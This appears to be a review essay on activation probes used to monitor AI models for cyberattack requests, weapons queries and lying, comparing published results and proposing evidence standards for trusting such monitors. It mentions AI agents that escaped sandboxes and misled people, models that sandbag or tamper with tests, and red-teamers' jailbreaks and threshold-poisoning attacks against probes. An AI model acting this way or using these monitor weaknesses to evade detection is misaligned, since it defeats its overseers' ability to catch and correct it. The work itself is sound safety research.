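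MultiMax avoids the dilution by using only the highest-scoring tokens, but a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to produce a high score. If scores are independent and one harmless stretch in a million crosses the threshold, a prompt with 1,000 stretches would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 would raise one 59% of the time. One MultiMax variant raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

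The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average of the token scores v in each window of ten tokens, using attention weights α, and keeps the highest average:

Score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where j runs from t − 9 to t

Adding long prompts to an ordinary attention probe's training data solved the problem about equally well, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations therefore already contained the necessary information.

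The new pooling rule helped much less with the other shifts. Probes using it missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 35.9% for those using ordinary attention, but the rule made almost no difference on jailbreaks or rewritten attacks. Long prompts were not a blind test of the new designs, because the researchers developed these designs after existing probes failed on long prompts and used test results to choose among the finished versions.

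Multi-turn attacks remained hard even though the training data included some. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.4% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. All the published false-alarm rates for these harmless conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set contains only about 61 of them.

### Combining the probe with a text-reading model

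Kramár and colleagues summarise each detector by a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. The best probe trained only on short prompts had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These errors contradict the paper's claim that the probe outperformed all the language models, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true order could differ. The published errors also fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 given in the paper. With a weight of 5, the probe's error would be about 3.6% and Flash's 3.1%.

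The stronger argument for the probe is its low cost, which the paper puts at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. A cascade accepts prompts that the probe scores below a low threshold, flags those it scores above a high one, and sends the rest to the language model. A cascade that consulted Flash on 8% of prompts had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars mostly overlap, so these results are stronger evidence of a large saving than of a gain in accuracy.

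Google has since put probes for detecting cyberattacks into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful. But they report error rates only on constructed test sets, so outsiders can't check how well the probes transferred to Gemini's live traffic. They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

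### A month of traffic at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second model reads the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block it. The training method averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, so a single odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm. Google DeepMind's design also uses short windows, but for a different reason.

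Before deployment, the researchers tested a version of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people hired to attack the system. The training data contained no exchanges from these red-teamers, so the test held out whole attackers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test is good evidence that the probe transfers to new attackers within one area of harm. The researchers cut conversations at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover inputs as long as Google DeepMind's.

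From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The paper gives the 0.05% as a share of all traffic, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, and less if some of the flagged exchanges were real attacks.

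This shows that the system could run on real traffic without blocking many people, but not how many attacks it missed. An attack that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the second model, so a probe that failed on a new kind of attack would lower the flag rate. To measure misses, Anthropic would need to label a sample of traffic the probe did not escalate. Harmful requests are rare, so the sample would have to be very large or include planted attacks.

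The traffic figures do offer some evidence about thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems, which used only text classifiers, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and these flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The thresholds therefore carried over from public conversations to production traffic without a large increase in false alarms, unlike those of the probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. The same comparison would be useful for Anthropic's probe.

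Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for its original classifiers. The comparison in the paper is less favourable, with rates of 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe. With the probe added, the two-stage system needed about one-eighth of the compute but flagged slightly more traffic.

Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts to get past the full system and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time, so the result is consistent with no improvement in robustness. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks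 against the two-stage system after participants in the programme had found none, so one group's failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that a more skilled group would fail too.

### Lies chosen by other people

A competition can test transfer more strictly than a company can, because someone other than the detector's builder chooses the data. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the website of a lie-detection competition, nine independent teams made the datasets, and the organisers ranked detectors by mean AUROC on the held-out ones. In *Red Team*, the call for those datasets, Cadenza Labs asked for lies that would be hard to detect with current methods and told the teams to keep their datasets private until the competition ended.

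The research organisation EleutherAI competed against 18 other teams and published an account of it. The detectors had to work on Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and on fine-tuned variants of these models. During the competition, teams could score their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. Detectors in one track could use only text, while those in the other could also use activations and output probabilities. The organisers supplied several baselines, including three probes and a smaller language model that judged each transcript. The table gives the baselines' AUROCs.

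| Baseline | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| Language-model judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |

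EleutherAI criticises Iris as too easy because the judge started with an average AUROC of 0.961. But all three probes were near chance on Nemotron's lies in Iris, so a probe can miss lies that are easy for a text reader to detect. Thresholds were also a problem, as the mean probe had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen's Iris lies but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635.

Many lies in the development data are false statements about the world, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. A judge with the right facts can catch these without any information about the other model's beliefs. EleutherAI tested the limits of this approach by collecting 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then pairing each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer.

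Three judge models separated the lies from identically worded honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models trained on similar text tend to be able to answer the same questions, so a judge can use its own ability to answer a question to predict whether another model can. A probe could also score well on this test by detecting how familiar a question is, so using identical replies does not rule out every shortcut.

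EleutherAI's final text-only detector averaged 0.926 on the two validation sets. The version with access to the model's internals averaged 0.945, but most of the extra information came from asking the suspect model to evaluate its own transcript. The team used a linear probe only for transcripts that contained tool calls and no factual claims the judge could check.

They limited the probe's role because their earlier probes had often done well on the development data and then fallen to chance or below on the leaderboard. EleutherAI had built a battery of 28 datasets with 6,168 examples, covering factual lies, denials of knowledge, sandbagging and concealment by agents, among other behaviours. After the competition, they tested five fixed linear probes on it. Each probe worked well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one dataset it had not seen.

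If a probe carried no information about any of the datasets, and each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding an inversion, the probe would show at least one inversion in 28 tests about half the time. Five independent probes would all show one about 3% of the time. EleutherAI's probes came from similar data, so they are not fully independent, but the team also saw deceptive examples score consistently below honest ones in several cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It would still help to know how many of the 140 probe-dataset combinations were inverted, since a probe that fails on one dataset in 28 is far more useful than one that fails on ten.

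### The private test

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on the ten private datasets. The organisers published 30 entries for these datasets in the track with access to internals. The winning method scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. After the competition, Al Zami and colleagues also scored several of their own detectors on the eight datasets whose models they could access.

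One was a plain logistic-regression probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and read at the middle layer. Its average AUROC was 0.784, which would have placed it fifth if every entry's average covered the same eight datasets. The best entry averaged 0.868. The probe scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on seven datasets, but 0.505 on lies told in the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower. No entry scored above 0.610 on the game.

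This result is better for simple probes than the validation sets suggested, but the ranking may overstate how well the probe compares with the official entries. The organisers changed the competition's starter code on 22 July, and it is unclear whether official entries read the fine-tuned Qwen models or only the base model. If they read only the base model, they lacked information that Al Zami and colleagues' probe used.

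They also scored random directions through activation space on each dataset. On seven of the eight, the best 2.5% of these directions had AUROCs of at least 0.727, and on two datasets the cutoff was above 0.85. The plain probe exceeded the cutoff by more than 0.01 on only three datasets. An AUROC of 0.8 on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a direction detects lying, because a difference in subject or style can separate the two classes along many directions. The probe's consistency across datasets is more convincing, since a random direction would often rank the two classes backwards on some of them.

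The choice of direction can make a large difference. Another of their detectors, which adds two directions built without labelled lies, had an AUROC of 0.189 on one fine-tuned model, compared with 0.766 for the plain probe on the same examples. When Al Zami and colleagues kept the models' reasoning instead of leaving it out, the detector's average over the eight datasets rose from 0.657 to 0.758, which would have been enough to move it from 16th place to seventh.

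The leading teams had averaged about 0.95 to 0.97 on the validation sets, but the best private average was 0.868. Part of the drop probably comes from tuning to the validation sets, since teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes for most of the competition and EleutherAI tried around 290 detector modules. The private datasets may also have been harder. Scoring each team's early submissions on the private data would help to separate the two causes. If later versions improved on Iris and Notus but not on the private datasets, the extra work mostly fitted the detectors to the leaderboard.

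## How much transfer to require before relying on a probe

The best average AUROC in the lie-detection competition, 0.868 on unseen datasets, could be good enough for some uses and far too low for others. Researchers who recommend different standards usually have different uses in mind. They also disagree about how much harm an unreliable monitor can do.

### What researchers recommend

Fomin asks for the least. Anyone who publishes a detector of malicious prompts should report its leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) scores beside its cross-validation scores, but Fomin sets no minimum score. Each fold takes minutes with logistic regression, so computing time is hardly a reason to skip the test. Fomin also warns that a small gap between the two scores doesn't guarantee safety, because neither test includes an attacker who adapts to the detector.

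Scores for individual datasets are useful even without a pass mark. At the default threshold, Fomin's probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of Dolly, a held-out set of ordinary instructions, and on 17.4% of the Enron emails, which were also held out. Someone monitoring an email assistant needs the Enron figure, which an average across datasets would hide.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI go much further, recommending that developers use probes now to monitor any potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking abilities. They cite recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, hacked organisations and tried to mislead people. They can't be sure why text-reading monitors weren't already in use on these agents, but they suspect cost. Probes cost less because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so without them, much of the traffic might not be monitored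 at all.

That argument works even if the probe is no better than the best text monitor, as long as the probe catches something without raising too many false alarms. The evidence on false alarms is weak, because the thresholds behind the study's recall figures came from the test data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also accept that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments.

FAR.AI is more cautious about using detectors to establish that a model is aligned. Its web article *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* says that effective lie detection does not exist, and that this makes a near-term path to high-confidence alignment very difficult to envision. The two positions are compatible because flagging an agent's action for review requires much less of a detector than certifying a model's goals.

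Natarajan and colleagues recommend that each organisation define the threats it faces and use probes matched to them. In their tests, choosing the best-matched probe for each dataset raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657 on sandbagging, but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on a game in which the model is told to lie. These gains are upper limits because the choice used test labels.

I think there is a better argument for a declared scope, which is that it makes the testing manageable.

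Someone who claims only that a probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks in a coding assistant can list the groups to test and collect labelled examples from them. A small number of examples can be enough to improve the probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding 32 labelled examples from the target distribution raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

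That remedy requires real examples of the behaviour, and nobody has any for strategic deception. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing specific behaviours that current models show, such as tampering with software tests to pass them. They consider this a different target from strategic deception, but one that researchers can test against.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues give reasons for pursuing each of their two hopes for lie detectors. In the weak hope, the detector is one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is enough. Someone might aim for this because the harm comes from what a model does, whatever it believes, and because a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to lie about it.

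The strong hope is to rule out a belief, such as a hidden goal, with at least 95% probability. The reason to aim this high is that the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal across many separate conversations, so it can pursue that goal consistently without being caught. Evidence about the model's beliefs would also help to interpret a single harmful action, which might otherwise be mistaken for an error that is unlikely to recur.

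A short calculation shows how different the demands are. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, the model denies it, and a detector scores the denial. The result changes the odds that the model is lying as follows:

If the detector flags the denial: new odds = old odds × recall / false-positive rate

If it does not: new odds = old odds × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

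FAR.AI's axial probe caught a median of 40% of the model organisms' lies at a 2% false-positive rate. A flag from such a probe multiplies the odds of a lie by 20, which raises a 10% probability to 69%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.61, which lowers the same 10% to only 6.4%. The probe would therefore be useful to an investigator looking for leads, but the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that the model was honest.

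The recall a probe needs before a negative result is reassuring depends on how likely the auditor already thought a lie was. At the same false-positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability of a lie from 10% to 5% if the recall is about 54%, but lowering it from 50% to 5% requires a recall of about 95%. Asking the question in many ways won't necessarily help, since a probe that misses a lie once may miss it every time.

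The recall figure must also hold for the lie in question. Cooney and colleagues sketch an argument that would support a claim like "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape its developer's control". The argument combines a measured miss rate with several assumptions. The model organisms used in the test must really believe what they deny. Models must not make their lies easier to detect when they recognise a test. And the testers must have put at least as much pressure on the detector as training a frontier model would.

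Cooney and colleagues consider all three unresolved. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak hope is plausible. Even on prompted lies, their best single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, a capable open-weight model, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

Smith and colleagues base the standard on what developers will do in response to a detector. They argue that developers need evidence that the detector works before they take a costly step because of it, such as pausing a deployment, especially when there is no clear behavioural evidence.

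### What happens when deception is rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are deceptive, and its probe has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe catches 90 deceptive exchanges and raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate π, the recall r and the false-positive rate f:

Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

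Precision here is 0.9%. If the false-positive rate rises to 5% because all the traffic comes from a group absent from training and calibration, there are 49,995 false alarms and precision falls to 0.18%. If only a tenth of the traffic comes from that group, the overall false-positive rate is 1.4%, but the group produces more than a third of the false alarms.

If recall fell instead, and the probe caught 40 deceptive exchanges rather than 90, total alarms would drop only from 10,089 to 10,039, which is well within ordinary variation.

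For half the alarms to be correct, the probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless examples needed to set a threshold that stays below a rate α with 95% confidence:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This is the same formula that bounds the failure rate across groups. It requires 299 examples for a 1% rate and about 33,000 for 0.009%. A busy service can collect that many, but a probe with a threshold that high would probably catch far fewer than 90% of deceptive exchanges.

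The guarantee also applies only to examples like those used to set the threshold. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction it has just read in a tool result. On new user tasks, thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20% for a text-based one. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been less than 0.2%.

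Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive people, so a single precision figure can mislead. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) addresses the same problem for fraud that uses synthetic video or audio, and advises reporting precision over a range of base rates. In one of its examples, a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% give a precision of 47.4%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, as in the service above, the same detector would have a precision of about 8%.

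### Adding a second reviewer

An operator can send the probe's alarms to a second reviewer, such as a stronger language model. Suppose this reviewer confirms 90% of the deceptive exchanges it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Final alarms | Deceptive exchanges caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe alone, 1% false positives | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
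| Probe alone, 5% false positives | 50,085 | 90 | 0.18% |
| Probe at 1%, then reviewer | 181 | 81 | 45% |
| Probe at 5%, then reviewer | 581 | 81 | 14% |
| Probe at 1%, then reviewer that wrongly confirms 10% | 1,081 | 81 | 7% |
| Probe at 1% with recall of 40%, then reviewer | 136 | 36 | 26% |

If a person spent five minutes on each final alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours with the probe alone and about 15 hours with a second-stage reviewer. The reviewer reads only 1% of the traffic, or 5% if the probe's false-positive rate rises, so a drifting threshold adds much less work when there is a second stage.

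The fifth row shows what happens if the two stages make similar mistakes. The probe has already flagged every harmless exchange that reaches the reviewer, such as fiction about fraud, and a language model may wrongly flag them too. The reviewer's false-positive rate therefore has to be measured on exchanges that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

Reviewers see only the exchanges the probe passes on, so they can't catch the ones it misses. In the last row, at most 40 of the 100 deceptive exchanges reach the second stage. An operator can lower the probe's threshold to pass on more of them, but this means more reviewing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* supports this arrangement, because using its probes and a prompted 70-billion-parameter model in sequence worked better than using either alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes caught about 43%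 of high-stakes cases and the prompted model caught about 55%, but the probes used roughly a millionth of the computation.

A probe with low precision can still be useful. The formula Kramár and colleagues state for choosing a threshold gives the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, this weighting would treat a missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. By that standard, the probe in the first row is worth running on its own, because the 90 cases it catches outweigh its 9,999 false alarms. It would not be worth running on its own if a miss were only as bad as 100 false alarms.

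### Existing numerical requirements

Before analysing the operating points, Gao set a minimum recall of 80% at two thresholds, meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% and 10%. A monitor that combined activations with text to detect high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957, but it failed the requirement because it caught only 64% of high-stakes inputs at the first threshold and 74% at the second. Gao doesn't present 80% as a universal standard.

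Duan counts a probe as stale after a model update if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or fallen below 0.70. Shire and Kim applied these criteria to their 18 main tests and found no stale probes, although false positives had at least doubled in ten of the tests. Across a larger set of layers, a rule based on the criteria flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A check based on the mean and spread of the probe's scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A pass mark for a monitor therefore has to be based on its performance at the threshold in use.

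### Requirements for each claim

The scheme below draws on these positions and on the failures described in earlier sections, but it is not a published standard. Gao has published a similar scheme with three levels: the activations contain the information, they improve on a monitor that sees the same text, and the alarm works at a locked threshold. Two of Gao's four test settings reached the second level, and none reached the third.

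| Claim | Groups to hold out | Score that counts | Threshold fixed in advance? | Baseline to beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The information is decodable | Source items and templates, and whole datasets if the claim extends beyond them | Mean | No | The same probe trained on shuffled labels |
| The model represents the concept | Topics, wordings, negations and tasks | Worst group | No | A text-only classifier, and random directions in interventions |
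| The monitor works within a stated scope | Later traffic, and each prompt family, kind of misuse and model version in the scope | Mean for false alarms, worst group for recall | Yes | The best text monitor the operator could afford |
| The monitor can be the only safeguard | All of these, plus attacks by outsiders who know about the probe | Worst group for both | Yes | All the safeguards it would replace, combined |

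A good average score over held-out groups is enough to support the modest claim that information is decodable. A text-only classifier that does equally well doesn't refute that claim, but it makes the result less interesting.

A claim about a concept is stronger, because it implies that the model uses the same representation in every group. If the probe's predictions are inverted on one group, that is a reason to doubt the claim, unless a probe fitted to several other groups also works on that one. The researcher also has to intervene on the representation. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, describes three tests of directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Every direction detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and subtracting it reduced the behaviour. But when the direction was removed altogether, the results depended on whether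 it came from a difference of means or from logistic regression. A direction can therefore pass the first two tests even if the model does not rely on it.

The size of the effect also needs to be compared with a control. In *Probing is not enough*, another forum post, removing a refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed it by two points. The post notes that most published probes don't come with a live model to experiment on, so outsiders must judge those probes from the paper and whatever its authors have released.

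For a monitor with a stated scope, the mean false-positive rate, weighted by expected traffic, determines the reviewers' workload. But one group can account for most of the false alarms without this showing in the mean. In Gao's agent test, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms at the stricter threshold, both on tasks involving Slack, the workplace chat service. They made up 14% of the harmless Slack cases and 2.7% of all harmless cases. Two alarms are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why the operator should look at each group. Recall, by contrast, has to meet the requirement in the worst group, because attackers will concentrate there.

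The baseline should be a monitor that the operator might use. Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal reader of the full input could predict at least as well as any probe. Beating a word-counting classifier shows that the probe picks up information that word counts miss, but an operator deciding what to buy needs to see the probe compared with a good language model at the same false-positive rate, along with the cost of each.

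A probe used as the only safeguard has to withstand people trying to defeat it. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who could insert harmful prompts into the stored harmless set used to reset a threshold. When these made up 1% of the set, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts after the reset. The probe also has to raise the alarm before the harm is done. Ho and colleagues give no credit for a warning that arrives after the victim has complied, and the same rule makes sense for an agent that has already leaked a password. None of the probes described so far has passed a test this demanding, and even a probe that passed on 17 unseen groups could still fail on up to 16% of new ones.

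### The cost of waiting

Strict requirements could do harm by blocking monitors that take little compute to run. If a service has no monitor, a probe that catches 40 of 100 deceptive exchanges is an improvement, even if its developers promised 90. Hollinsworth and colleagues would add that agents are already causing incidents, and that assembling tests on dozens of independent groups could take years.

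But people change their other precautions when they trust a monitor. Suppose the service already has a text monitor that catches 60 of the 100 deceptive exchanges, and the operator replaces it with the probe because the probe caught 90% in a random-split test. If the probe catches 40 on real traffic, 20 more deceptive exchanges get through, while the operator believes the service has become safer. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post about models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, warns of this kind of false confidence in monitors that work only on their training data. Reviewers who see 111 false alarms for every real one may also stop reading carefully.

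Each argument is right about a different kind of decision. An operator needs little evidence of transfer to add a probe that only sends cases to a second reviewer, provided that they have measured how many alarms it raises on current traffic and keep the existing safeguards. Removing a safeguard, or releasing a model because a probe found no deception, should wait for the evidence in the relevant row of the table. Hollinsworth and colleagues' recommendation is reasonable for the first kind of decision, and an operator who follows it can start collecting the evidence for the second from live traffic.
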